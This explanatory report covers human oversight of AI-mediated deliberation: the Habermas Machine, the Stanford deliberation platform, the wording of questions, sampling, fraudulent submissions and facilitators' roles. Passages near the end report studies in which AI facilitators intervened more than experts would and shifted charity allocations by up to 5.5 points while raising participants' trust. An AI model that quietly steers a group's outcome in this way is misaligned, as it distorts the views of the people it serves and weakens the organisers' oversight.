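# Human Oversight of AI-Mediated Deliberation: Facilitators, Fairness Checks and the Reading of Results

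## How AI-mediated deliberation works and where people oversee it

In AI-mediated deliberation, people give their views on a shared question and an AI system moderates, combines or summarises those views. The organiser may be a city council that wants residents' opinions on a road scheme, a company choosing rules for its product, or a research group. Human oversight covers what people do to keep the AI's part accurate and fair, from setting the question to deciding what to do with the resulting text.

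### Deliberation and Fishkin's trilemma

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) defines deliberation as communication in which a group exchanges reasons, weighs them and looks for decisions that its members can justify to everyone affected. In *Deliberative Democracy*, the Stanford political scientist James Fishkin stresses that deliberation needs good information, discussion in good faith and a balanced account of the competing arguments.

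Fishkin built the Deliberative Poll on this idea. Organisers draw a random sample of a few hundred people, give them balanced briefing papers, alternate small-group talk with questions to experts, and survey everyone before and after. As Fishkin (2019) explains in *Democracy When the People Are Thinking*, the method rests on the claim that the sample reaches the conclusions the whole population would reach if it could think the matter through under good conditions. The claim fails if the sample differs from the population in demographics or starting attitudes, or if something distorted the discussion.

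Such events stay small because of what Fishkin calls the trilemma of democratic reform. Three goals conflict: political equality (each person's voice counts the same), participation (as many people as possible take part) and deliberation (those people think the issue through). Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, consider each pair of goals. A large election secures equality and participation, but voters need not think about the question. An open online forum offers participation and some deliberation, but organised interests and people with better access can dominate it. A Deliberative Poll secures equality and deliberation for its sample but leaves everybody else out.

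AI is meant to make deliberation cheaper to run. Citizens' assemblies, which bring a small group of citizens together to recommend policy, typically have between 50 and 200 members, according to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026). Each extra member adds to the cost of facilitators, venues and travel. Software that moderates a discussion or reads submissions adds mostly computing costs, which, according to the same paper, have fallen roughly tenfold a year for work of the same quality. These savings go to the organisers. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion moves on. Its remedy is to delegate that work to AI representatives, which saves people time but removes much of the thinking that deliberation was supposed to make them do.

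### Three uses of AI

AI systems in this field mainly write group statements, moderate live discussion or summarise large numbers of submissions. *Agora* (2026) cites a more detailed list by McKinney of eleven possible uses in a citizens' assembly alone, beginning with helping to set the agenda.

A group statement is a text the AI writes to express what the members of a group have in common. The running example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built and named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of communication and public reason.

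The best-documented case of live moderation is the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, a video-meeting system that more than 30,000 people had used by the end of 2025. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes how it runs. People talk in rooms of 8 to 15 with no moderator present. Anyone who wants to speak joins a visible queue and gets 45 seconds. Anyone silent for about three minutes gets a private prompt. The room moves to the next agenda item when at least two people, and more than half of those answering a poll, vote in favour. Most of this is ordinary programming. AI transcribes the speech, scores it for toxicity and tracks which prepared arguments the room has neglected, so that a prompt can mention one.

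The platform handles large numbers of people by running many small conversations at once. Its largest event, in December 2022, put 7,863 people from 32 countries into 890 rooms. Gelauff and colleagues also cite a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to a face-to-face group with a human moderator, a video call with a human moderator, or the platform without one. Opinions shifted similarly in all three, which suggests that removing the human moderator had little effect on people's final opinions, though it is weak evidence about the quality of the discussion.

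Summarising is the use closest to routine government work. An agency that invites comments on a draft regulation may receive a huge number, many nearly identical, which staff have to read, sort and condense. Earlier platforms such as Pol.is avoided this reading by having participants vote on one another's short statements and using software to group people who vote alike. A language model can process free text, including the reasons people give, which votes do not record. But Enríquez and colleagues point out that minority views are often scarce both in the text that models learn from and in the summaries they write.

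Who can notice an AI's mistake depends on how the AI is used. Participants who are shown a group statement can tell whether it fits their own views. An official who receives a summary of 20,000 comments has probably read few of them, and the people who wrote the comments may never see the summary.

### The Habermas Machine step by step

The machine consists of two language models and a voting rule. In the original experiments, a session on one question took about 15 minutes and went as follows.

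1. Each participant writes a short paragraph answering a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and gives reasons.
2. A *generative model* reads all the opinions and drafts many candidate group statements, for example 32.
3. A *reward model* takes one participant's opinion and one candidate, and estimates how far that participant would agree with it. Repeating this for every pairing yields a predicted ranking of the candidates for each person.
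4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, as if the participants had voted. The top candidates in this simulated election go to the group.
5. The participants rank those candidates themselves, and the winner becomes the initial group statement.
6. Each participant writes a critique of it. The machine drafts revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the initial statement, and runs its simulated election again.
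7. The participants rank the revised statements, then choose between the initial winner and the revised one.

With five participants and 32 candidates, step 3 requires 5 × 32 = 160 predictions. The machine then keeps only the order of the scores, not their sizes. An earlier version added up the scores, which assumes that one person's strength of feeling is comparable with another's and rewards anyone who exaggerates.

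The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time. A candidate that beats each of the others wins. If no candidate does, because the majorities form a cycle, the method looks at chains of pairwise victories and rates each chain by its weakest victory.

An invented example shows why this favours compromise. Suppose there are three statements on the voting age: A would lower it, B would lower it for local elections only, and C would keep it. The reward model predicts that two participants rank them A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and the fifth ranks them B, A, C. Only one participant puts B first, but B wins because it beats both A and C by three votes to two. If the model wrongly predicted A, B, C for the fifth participant, A would beat both B and C by three to two and win instead.

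One wrong prediction can therefore change the winner in a group of five. The real vote in step 5 can correct this if B is still on the list, but participants cannot vote for a statement that the simulated election has removed. Tessler and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or who struggle to put their views into words. They also report that the simulated election, which participants do not see, contributed more than any other part of the system to the high approval its statements received.

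### What the 2024 experiments found

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) reports experiments in which 5,734 people in the UK deliberated in groups of up to five. Participants rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators. They preferred the AI's text in 56% of cases, according to *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, a digest from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Groups that used the AI ended less divided than they began, while groups that talked without a mediator did not. Revised statements won more approval than initial ones and gave minority opinions somewhat more weight than their share of the group. The main findings held in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people that matched the country's demographics.

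The 56% is a modest margin. The human mediators were also ordinary participants, one picked at random in each group, so the figure does not show how the machine would compare with a trained facilitator. The machine's advantage in speed is clearer, since it produced statements in seconds and the human mediators needed several minutes.

The technology is also old. The reward model was based on Chinchilla, a model family that DeepMind introduced in 2022. After training on people's rankings, it predicted preferences better than a much larger general-purpose model without that training. This suggests that training on the task helps, but it is very weak evidence of how models from late 2026 would perform.

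### What the design leaves out

Some critics reject agreement as the aim of deliberation. Even if agreement is the aim, the Habermas Machine omits work that most deliberations need, as its developers acknowledge.

The Habermas Machine does not check facts. If all five participants believe a false figure, that figure is common ground, and the simulated election does not penalise it, because the reward model estimates agreement, not truth. Tessler and colleagues explain that the original design deliberately set aside the substance of opinions and concentrated on combining them fairly. The Stanford platform does not correct speakers either, because its designers carried over the rules for human moderators in Deliberative Polls, who must not correct false statements or add outside information. The platform does display arguments that people have vetted beforehand. In both systems, accuracy depends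 heavily on what organisers prepare before anyone speaks or writes.

Participants deal only with the AI mediator, never with one another, an arrangement known as caucus mediation. People may be franker this way, but they lose the trust and empathy that can grow when people talk face to face. Other software or a person has to gather the opinions, share out speaking time and keep order. The mediator also treats every opinion as sincere, so someone who deliberately misstates their position may skew the statement it writes. That statement is a proposal, which the group can reject.

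### The people around the system

The *commissioning body* is the government, company or organisation that orders the process and will act on its result. The *facilitator* is responsible for how each session runs while it is under way. *Participants* supply the contributions (opinions, reasons, critiques and votes), and only they know first-hand what they meant. A *reviewer* checks or corrects the AI's output before anyone uses it. An *auditor* is separate from the people running the process and tests whether it worked as they claimed. In a small project the same person may well be both facilitator and reviewer, but the auditor has to be somebody else.

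These people can intervene at four points.

| Point | What they have in front of them | Who can step in | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the session | The question, the briefing material, the list of participants | Commissioning body, facilitator, auditor | Reword the question, vet the arguments, widen recruitment, test the AI |
| During the session | Live talk, written opinions, early drafts | Facilitator, participants | Pause or redirect the discussion, deal with abuse, criticise a draft |
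| On the output | A group statement or summary | Reviewer, participants, auditor | Compare it with the contributions, correct it, challenge it, withhold it |
| Before a decision | The checked output and the record of the process | Commissioning body, auditor | Decide how much weight the output can bear, report on the process, give reasons |

Existing systems cover the entries in this table unevenly. The Stanford platform has its strongest human oversight during the session. Its software flags possible abuse, and a human supervisor decides how to respond. Administrators can silence a speaker, block someone permanently or move a whole room to another point in the agenda, while helpers can only watch and report. In the Habermas Machine's published procedure, participants do all the checking by ranking and critiquing statements, and no reviewer reads a statement before the group receives it.

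Zaghouani proposes a fuller set of powers. Facilitators could veto any output if they recorded their reasons. Objections from a set share of active participants, such as 20%, would force a reconsideration. Independent auditors could inspect the logs, and a contract would fix how the commissioning body may use the result. Zaghouani offers this design for others to test and reports no trial results.

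In a group of five, participants can check the statement themselves because each of them can read all five opinions. They can't realistically read a thousand, and nobody might notice if a statement rested on views that no one had submitted. Tessler and colleagues suggest building up the statement in layers. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, then one for the ten clusters together. Each of these 111 statements would draw on only ten texts, so a person could check any of them against its sources. The idea still needs testing in real settings, and an obvious hazard is that a view with one supporter at every table, or a hundred in all, could disappear in the first layer.

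## Checking the question, the participants and the submissions before the AI starts

An AI can summarise every contribution faithfully and still mislead if the question steered people or the wrong people answered it. Organisers can correct these faults easily before the AI reads anything, but later they may have to ask everyone again.

### Wording and approving the question

Tessler and colleagues point out that poll answers can change with the wording of the question. Deliberation has the same weakness, because the AI works only from people's replies. People asked "Should we lower the voting age to 16?" are likely to argue yes or no. Someone who would prefer 17, or 16 for local elections only, has to volunteer that answer. If nobody does, the AI has no material for such a compromise. Asking "At what age should people be able to vote, and in which elections?" lets people give those answers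 directly.

In October 2023 the UK government asked the public about a plan to end tobacco sales to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009. One question was whether warning notices in shops would need to change "when the law comes into effect". *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that 71.8% agreed, while only 63.2% agreed with the sales ban itself. Some people who agreed about the notices explained in a text box that they opposed the ban and meant only that the notices would have to match it. Other opponents ticked "disagree". Opponents were therefore counted on both sides, and anyone who saw only the 71.8% could mistake it for support for the ban.

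The commissioning body often drafts the question and may want a particular answer. In the British case, the governments proposing the measures also ran the consultation, and the King's Speech announced the legislation a month before the consultation closed. The commissioning body should be able to propose the wording but not approve it alone. An auditor, or a small panel with members from each side of the dispute, should sign it off. They can try the question on a dozen people who disagree with one another and look for answers that do not fit it. They should also read the instructions to the AI, because a neutral question does little good if the AI is told to look for evidence of support.

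### Lottery, quota and open call

A lottery, like a Deliberative Poll, starts with a random draw. Organisers then usually choose among those who accept, so that the group matches the population in age, sex and similar traits. This gives the best grounds for generalising to the wider public, but it is expensive, and people who refuse the invitation may differ from those who accept. The practitioner blog post *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (Consultation Guru, 2026) adds that no sample captures every interest in a diverse community. A lottery will probably miss a single person whose specialist knowledge may change an argument.

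With quotas, organisers set a target for each group and recruit until they have filled it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 German adults this way, using an online panel run by the polling company Ipsos. In their sample, 31.0% had a high level of education, close to the 30.0% in official statistics. But quotas balance only the traits that organisers measure, and everyone in this sample had already chosen to join a survey panel. Quotas quickly produce a reasonable spread of backgrounds, though they give weaker grounds for generalising than a lottery does.

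Anyone can respond to an open call. After officials removed fraudulent responses to the British smoking consultation, 27,921 remained, including 896 from organisations. People aged 75 or over made up 2.4% of the individuals who responded but 8.7% of the population. Those aged 45 to 54 made up 24.3% of the individuals who responded, nearly twice their share of the population. Open calls are useful for finding arguments, practical objections and people with an unusual stake, but their percentages describe only those who chose to respond.

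Better AI analysis does not fix any of this. Consultation Guru suggests using small deliberative groups to set a direction or explore options, and keeping hard final choices open to anyone with a specific interest. Organisers with enough resources could also collect arguments through an open call and ask a group chosen by lottery to weigh them.

### How people react to learning that AI is involved

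The German survey experiment tested whether AI puts people off deliberation. In February 2025, each respondent read six short descriptions, drawn at random from twelve, of tasks such as summarising contributions or checking facts. Three assigned the task to AI and three to humans, in otherwise near-identical words. After each description, respondents rated their interest in taking part from 1 to 7 and answered five questions about the quality they expected.

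AI lowered interest by an average of 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.34), a small shift of about 0.15 of a standard deviation. But the share of people willing to take part fell from 47.4% to 40.0%, so an organiser would lose roughly one willing participant in six. The share expecting good quality fell from 56.9% to 47.5%.

The drop in interest was larger among people who saw greater risks in AI, by 0.13 for each extra point on a seven-point risk scale. It was smaller among people who saw more benefits in AI, used it more often or thought it could have human qualities such as a sense of humour. Attitudes to technology in general made no difference. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also found that income and education had no significant effect on willingness to take part overall. An organiser could therefore fill every demographic quota and still end up with a group unusually comfortable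 with AI. Asking recruits about AI when they sign up, and comparing their answers with a population survey, would reveal this.

Respondents disliked the use of AI to summarise contributions and combine opinions, which is most of what the Habermas Machine does. They objected much less to its use for fact-checking. Among the 761 who had shown little interest in at least one AI-run format, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans.

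None of these people used an AI system or turned down a real invitation. Each also saw both versions, which may have drawn attention to the contrast. Attitudes may also have changed since early 2025. The Habermas Machine experiments, in which participants preferred the AI's text, do not contradict the result, because those participants had already agreed to take part.

It is better for organisers to tell participants which tasks the AI performs and who checks them, even if this might lower turnout, and to offer a human reader to anyone who wants one. People are entitled to decide who or what interprets their political views, and someone who distrusts AI cannot decline, or read its output with extra care, without knowing it is being used. If participants found out only after the decision, the damage would also be greatest among those who were already suspicious. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did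 not test whether a fuller explanation would make people more willing to take part.

### Fake and coordinated submissions

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution across much of Southern California, voted 7–5 against fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the plan, while an agenda item normally draws a handful. A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, a company that sells AI-assisted advocacy campaigns. How the campaign used AI is unclear, and CiviClick did not answer the newspaper's questions.

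The flood of emails made the district's staff suspicious, and its cybersecurity team wrote to a small number of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their message and three knew nothing about it. The three denials are alarming, but five replies are too few to estimate the share of senders who were unaware. Even if the replies came from a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 95%. A hundred replies would narrow it to roughly ten points either way. The district itself said it had too few replies to reach a conclusion. The emails' effect on the vote is also uncertain, because a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge the rules in court.

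Software can make every letter different, so asking the named sender is still the most direct check on this kind of message. An opinion article in the Star-Telegram describes a similar campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area, which was discovered when ten residents said that emails in their names were forged.

Cruder fakes leave technical traces. The British smoking consultation received 118,756 responses, and officials judged 90,835 of them fraudulent. Their data did not match the route a person would take when filling in the form by hand, and many were duplicates that arrived rapidly from a few internet addresses. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) summarises research by Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, which found that almost all the fraudulent responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Four in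 five genuine respondents supported the restrictions. If every genuine respondent answered that question, counting the fakes would have cut apparent support from 80% to about 19%.

Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that the fake responses consisted entirely of multiple-choice answers, so they contained no text for an AI to have written, although *The Guardian* called the senders AI bots. It also reports that the researchers could not verify the officials' classification. The officials' evidence sounds strong, but their department had proposed restrictions on disposable vapes and also decided that some 90,000 responses opposing those restrictions were fake. An independent auditor should be able to inspect the evidence for a decision like that.

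Organisers should exclude submissions only because of how they arrived, not because of the opinions they express or because an AI helped write them. Tessler and colleagues suggest that AI could coach participants who struggle to put their views into words, and a letter written with such help can be sincere. Coordination is not fraud either, because a thousand people who knowingly send the same letter are a thousand real people making one argument. Since an AI may treat repetition as a sign of importance, organisers can group near-identical letters, give the AI one copy with the number of confirmed senders, and keep the originals for the auditor.

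Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, note that US law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive and focuses on the substance of distinct arguments. But journalists report the totals, which can be badly wrong. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, found that anyone who attached a file to a comment on the federal website could claim to represent up to 999,999 people, and that the site added this number to its public count. In their test, one count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. In September 2026, the agency that runs the site removed the form's question about how many people a commenter represents.

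### Participants who misstate their views

Real participants can also be insincere. Rankings remove the reward for exaggerating, but someone can still gain by misreporting the order of their preferences. Compromise B won in the earlier voting-age example. Suppose one participant, whose true order is A, B, C, ranks B last in the group's vote. C now beats B by three to two, A still beats C, and B still beats A, so the three statements tie. That participant has blocked a clear win for the compromise, at the risk of ending up with C. Changing the voting rule would not remove the problem, because Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that under any rule that chooses a single winner from three or more possible winners, voters can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking, unless one voter dictates the result.

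Organisers cannot reliably detect exaggeration, because an exaggerated opinion can read exactly like a sincere extreme one. If a participant's rankings contradict what they wrote, the facilitator can ask why, but the person may have changed their mind, as deliberation is meant to allow. The attention checks common in surveys catch carelessness, but a careful liar would pass them all. In the German experiment, a check hidden in a grid of questions caught 342 people and an open question caught 11, and the researchers excluded only those who failed at least two of the three checks.

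Asking participants to declare their interests helps a little. The British consultation required everyone to declare any links to the tobacco industry, and 307 respondents declared links. Officials summarised their views but set them aside when deciding policy. They did not ask about links to the vaping industry, although the proposals would have affected it directly. Declarations also work only if people answer honestly. When organisers suspect a contribution but cannot prove anything, they can at least rerun the AI without it to see whether the result depends on it.

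### Consent and privacy

Organisers may need to link a political opinion to a name, an email address or an internet address to confirm that a submission is genuine. UK and EU data protection law puts political opinions, religious beliefs and health information in a special category, which organisations may use only with explicit consent or on another listed ground. The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC, 2023) added internet addresses to the privacy notice for the smoking consultation after publishing it, so early respondents may have read a notice that did not mention these addresses. Organisers should decide which identifiers they need before they open the form.

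One person can verify identities and replace names with codes, so that the AI receives only codes and text. In a group of five, details in the text such as a rare illness or an unusual job may still identify someone, so a reviewer should remove them before the AI can repeat them in a group statement.

Participants also need to know what will happen to their words afterwards. The Habermas Machine's developers trained it on rankings from earlier participants and published the data they collected. The reward model's predictions about each participant are new information about that person's politics. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants these predictions so they can correct them. Each person should see only the predictions about themselves, unless the group has agreed otherwise.

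Publishing submissions creates a similar conflict. Public Comment Search's *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?* lets Southern Californians search for comments to the South Coast regulator that someone else submitted in their names. The same search may also show a stranger what a resident actually wrote.

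## What human facilitators do while an AI moderates or drafts

Once a discussion begins, the facilitator can no longer change who was invited and can seldom change the question. The facilitator still has to share out speaking time, keep people on the subject, draw out quiet participants, deal with false statements, handle abuse or distress, and often help the group produce a text. Software does some of these jobs at least as well as a person, but does others badly or not at all.

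### Automated and human moderation compared

The best direct comparison is the Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to the Stanford platform or to human moderators, in person or on video. Researchers ran it with the national parliament in November 2023, and Herne and Grönlund describe the design in *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?*. The trial drew 671 participants from a stratified random sample of 30,000 Finns. Groups of about ten discussed four citizens' initiatives, two on drug policy and two on fuel prices and taxes. The procedure was the same for everyone except for how they met.

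Opinions shifted in similar ways and became less polarised under all three arrangements, and people learned about the issues. Lovio, in *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*, adds that almost all participants thought the event was a success and that automated moderation cost considerably less.

The human moderators were a realistic mixture. Huttunen's *Facilitators as guardians of inclusion?* surveyed 20 of them and found both professionals and non-professionals. But the trial's 671 participants formed only about 67 groups, so it could have missed small differences.

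### Speaking time and quiet participants

Software is well suited to keeping time. The Stanford platform gives every turn the same time limit and lets a person with an urgent point interrupt for 15 seconds while the speaker's clock stops. A human chair who knows or likes some of the speakers would struggle to be as even-handed.

Getting quiet people to use their turn is harder. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested an AI facilitator on 138 groups of three, who had to pick the best of three job candidates in a text chat. Each member held some facts that the others lacked, so the group had to pool what they knew to find the right answer. After each message, a language model scored from 0 to 100 how much each of three moves would help: summarising, prompting a quiet member, or arguing for another candidate. If the best score was above 70,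 the model wrote a message and sent it unless somebody had posted in the meantime. The model was not given the right answer.

Without the AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) agreed on the right candidate. With it, 26 of 46 did (56.5%), whether the AI wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. Part of this gain may reflect a push towards agreement, because a group succeeded only if all three members chose correctly, and groups with the AI were much more likely to be unanimous. Some members wrote far more than others, and the AI's prompts did not even this out. But when the AI wrote to the whole group, members shared more of the facts about the right candidate that only one of them knew (2.3 on average, against 1.7).

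In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 participants, again in groups of three, discussed how to divide real donations among charities, a question with no right answer. AI facilitation did not significantly increase agreement or make participation more equal. Participants still preferred having it and gave inclusiveness as their main reason. *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (2026) does report more balanced speaking times after AI feedback, but from only seven groups.

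Facilitators therefore cannot rely on participants' impression that everybody had a say. They should keep track of who has shared what they know. Someone who prefers to listen needs no prompting, but if a bus driver has said nothing about a plan to move the bus stops, a direct question from a facilitator may well draw out more than a third automatic prompt.

### Keeping to the subject and dealing with false statements

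The Stanford platform keeps people on topic mainly by showing the agenda and relevant arguments beside the video. It suggests moving on when 90% and then 100% of an item's time has passed, and it moves the group on automatically at 120%, except on the last item. Gelauff and colleagues report that the displayed agenda was enough to keep most conversations on topic, but give no figures. AI can also raise arguments that a group has neglected. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) found in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* that a bot could do this even when people knew it was an AI.

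The facilitator should judge whether a digression matters, since this can't be determined from the time it takes, and should have the power to give participants more time. Residents who keep returning to parking during a discussion of cycle lanes may be avoiding the question, or they may have found the main objection to the plan.

The AI in these systems does little to correct factual errors, mostly by design. The Stanford platform has a better way to settle disputes, which is to ask a panel of experts. In the last 15 minutes, a room can write questions for the panel, rank them and submit two. A facilitator who hears a doubtful figure can point to the briefing material or suggest a question for the panel, which avoids taking sides between speakers. If the AI says something false, the facilitator should correct it immediately, because participants may assume that the organisers endorse it.

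### Abuse and distress

The Stanford platform flags possible abuse using a word list and toxicity scores, and participants can report one another. When a report concerns abuse or straying off topic, the platform first polls the uninvolved participants in the room, then passes the result to a human supervisor.

Enríquez and colleagues note that modern classifiers are much better than older rule-based filters at identifying harassment and incivility in context. But *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era*, a research review by Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues (2025), found that language models struggle with irony, humour and social norms. A system that works from a transcript also misses what people do not put into words, such as crying or switching off a camera.

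A person should choose the response. Korre and colleagues describe how human moderators informally escalate, from mild steps such as talking to the offender, to warnings, and then to disciplinary action. If a participant is distressed, the facilitator should instead send a private message, offer a break, or let them leave without losing any payment.

### Drafting a shared text

AI's strongest results are in drafting. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments preferred the AI's statements to those of untrained human mediators. *Beyond Moderation*, a Stanford working paper, describes a platform where an AI writes a series of consensus statements for people to vote on between rounds. Tessler and colleagues see the main benefits as saving time, treating people fairly and reaching large numbers, more than any "superhuman" skill at mediation.

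The facilitator should still decide whether the group needs a draft and when to show it. People who see a draft after talking for only ten minutes may start editing sentences before they have explored much of their disagreement.

### Knowing when to step in

A facilitator may lose participants by letting a quarrel run too long, but stepping in too often causes resentment. *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity on Attitude towards the Online Deliberation* (2019) reports an experiment with 510 participants in Singapore, in which heavier moderation made people see the procedure as less fair and the resulting policy as less legitimate.

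Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, compared when people and language models would intervene in a discussion. They sampled 1,224 excerpts of six comments each from Wikipedia and Reddit discussions, public consultations, debates and broadcasts, of which 721 were usable. Ten experts in computational social science and six open models rated whether a facilitator should respond to each excerpt by encouraging participants, discouraging something such as rudeness, or not intervening.

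Most of the experts usually chose not to intervene. The models chose to intervene much more often, mainly to offer praise. In 36 excerpts, no expert agreed with the majority of the models. In the five most extreme of these, people were telling stories or comparing experiences, which apparently prompted the models to offer encouragement.

The researchers also tested whether software could predict when real facilitators had spoken. ModernBERT, a small classifier they trained for the task, was generally more reliable than the language models. On a collection of facilitated story-sharing conversations, it identified 63% of the moments when the facilitator stepped in, but 59% of the interventions it predicted were wrong. Both people and models were better at recognising when no one needed to intervene.

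These results are weak evidence about the best current systems, because the language models date from 2024 and early 2025 and were run in compressed form. The experts saw short excerpts without the history that a facilitator would know, and often disagreed with one another, so there was no agreed right answer. Organisers can check a newer model by running it silently beside a human facilitator for a few sessions and comparing the moments each chooses.

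### Reflection before the discussion

AI can also help before a discussion starts. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, ran a randomised trial with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies by text, such as police use of live facial recognition. Beforehand, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they knew and how an opponent might reason. Others wrote answers to similar questions on their own, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

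The researchers scored the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which measures, among other things, how well people justify their views and whether they respect counterarguments. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups, so about 62% of them beat the median video group. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the groups that had reflected in writing. Written reflection alone had no detectable benefit over the video.

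In the 303 groups with both a supporter and an opponent of the policy, the chatbot's advantage over the video was 0.38. The 88 one-sided groups showed no difference, but with only about 29 of them in each condition, a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

The chatbot does not seem to have steered people's opinions. During the reflection stage, 30.1% of its users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17.4% of those who watched the video. But by the end of the discussion, opinions had shifted by about the same amount and in the same direction in all three conditions.

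The scoring is the weakest part of the trial. The same language model, Gemma 4, ran the reflection chats and scored the discussions, so it may have given higher scores to phrasing that participants had picked up from it. The researchers checked its scores against another model and against human judgements of 108 messages and found them reliable, but such a check could miss a slight bias. Even so, seven minutes of reflection is worth trying with a divided group if the facilitator has read the chatbot's instructions and tested it first.

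### Three ways to divide the work

*Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups* (2026) points out that the same recap can be a quiet cue when the AI stays backstage and an official move when it addresses the whole group. Participants are also more likely to defer to the AI's framing when it speaks aloud. An AI with more authority needs clearer rules for stopping it. The studies above did not test such rules, so the conditions in this table are proposals.

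| Arrangement | Pause when | Take over when |
|---|---|---|
| The AI drafts and a person edits | A sentence has no contribution behind it, a participant's main point is missing, or the draft identifies someone | A second draft has the same fault, or the group rejects the draft's framing |
| The AI runs the session and a person watches several rooms | Someone makes a threat, seems distressed or reveals private details about another person; the AI says something false or takes a side | The problem calls for a conversation with someone, or the AI repeats its mistake |
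| The AI works alone | Any abuse flag, a failed transcript, or any participant pressing a stop button | Nobody is there to take over, so the session ends and a named person contacts the participants |

When a person edits every AI draft, someone reads the text before the group sees it, but the editor gains power over the wording. Facilitators should keep the original draft so that participants can compare the two versions. Participants still need a way to challenge the final statement.

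A person watching several rooms can easily take on too many. The Stanford monitor shows how many people are in each room, where they are on the agenda and how long ago anyone spoke. It also lets supervisors listen unseen, which organisers should tell participants in advance. Suppose each room produces three flags an hour and each flag takes two minutes to judge. Ten rooms would then take up the whole hour, leaving no time for problems the software doesn't flag. Five rooms would leave half the hour free. Organisers can measure the number of flags and the time each takes in a pilot. If two rooms need help at once, the facilitator should pause one.

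There is much less evidence for letting the AI work alone. The Finnish trial does not provide it, because a few administrators normally supervise the Stanford platform, even though no moderator sits in the room. Córdova's and Parisi's participants were online volunteers in short text chats about job candidates and charities, topics unlikely to upset anyone. Tsirmpas and colleagues recommend against unsupervised use. It may be acceptable for practice sessions or routine choices, but not for a painful subject or a discussion that will inform a public decision.

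### A session in which the facilitator steps in

In this invented case, a city council asks residents whether to close a road to through traffic. An AI runs five video rooms of ten people, and one facilitator watches them all. The platform has the Stanford tools and a pause button.

Twenty minutes in, a woman in the third room says that a car hit her son on the road last spring. The next speaker remarks calmly that parents should watch their children. The remark contains no listed word and gets a low toxicity score, so the software does not flag it. The woman switches off her camera. Three minutes later, the AI sends her a standard prompt saying that she has been quiet for a while and the group would like to hear from her.

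Another resident reports the remark as abusive. The council has turned off the poll that would normally follow, because a vote would draw more attention to the woman's distress. The report goes straight to the facilitator instead. He reads the last few minutes of the transcript and pauses the room, which also stops the automatic prompts. He writes to the woman privately and offers her a break, a conversation or the chance to leave with full payment.

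The facilitator then appears on screen and reminds everyone that they may argue about what causes accidents but may not criticise one another's families. He gives no opinion on the road closure. He also sends a private message to the person who made the remark, who may not have realised how it sounded. If it happened again, that person would get a formal warning.

The woman decides to stay but not to speak for now. The facilitator turns off her prompts, restarts the discussion with the lost minutes added back, and listens until a few people have spoken. He records what he did and why, then checks the other four rooms.

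At the end, the AI drafts a statement saying that residents disagreed about whether parents or drivers are responsible for road safety. The facilitator withholds it because only one person had raised parents' responsibility, and the group had spent most of its time on bus routes and deliveries. He asks for a new draft and checks it before the residents see it.

### Human facilitators are biased too

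*Reason Against the Machine* (2021), a review of research on mass online deliberation, notes that human moderators may be biased and gives this as a reason to study automation. A facilitator who favours closing the road might cut opponents of the closure short a little sooner without noticing, whereas an automatic queue would give both sides the same time. Well-meaning facilitators also differ in their habits. In the study by Tsirmpas and colleagues, some experts wanted to encourage speakers in roughly 20–30% of excerpts and others in 35–40%, so a participant's experience may depend on who is in charge.

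This is a good argument for letting software manage speaking order and time, but it only weakly supports handing over the rest of the facilitator's work, because an AI that chooses which argument to raise or how to sum up can also influence the result. In the charity experiments, AI facilitators shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. Parisi and colleagues found that participants also reported greater trust in the process under the conditions where these shifts occurred.

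A bias in the software could push every room at an event the same way, whereas the biases of facilitators running different rooms may partly cancel out. Comparing the AI-run rooms with one another would not reveal this bias, so organisers should run a few rooms without the AI.

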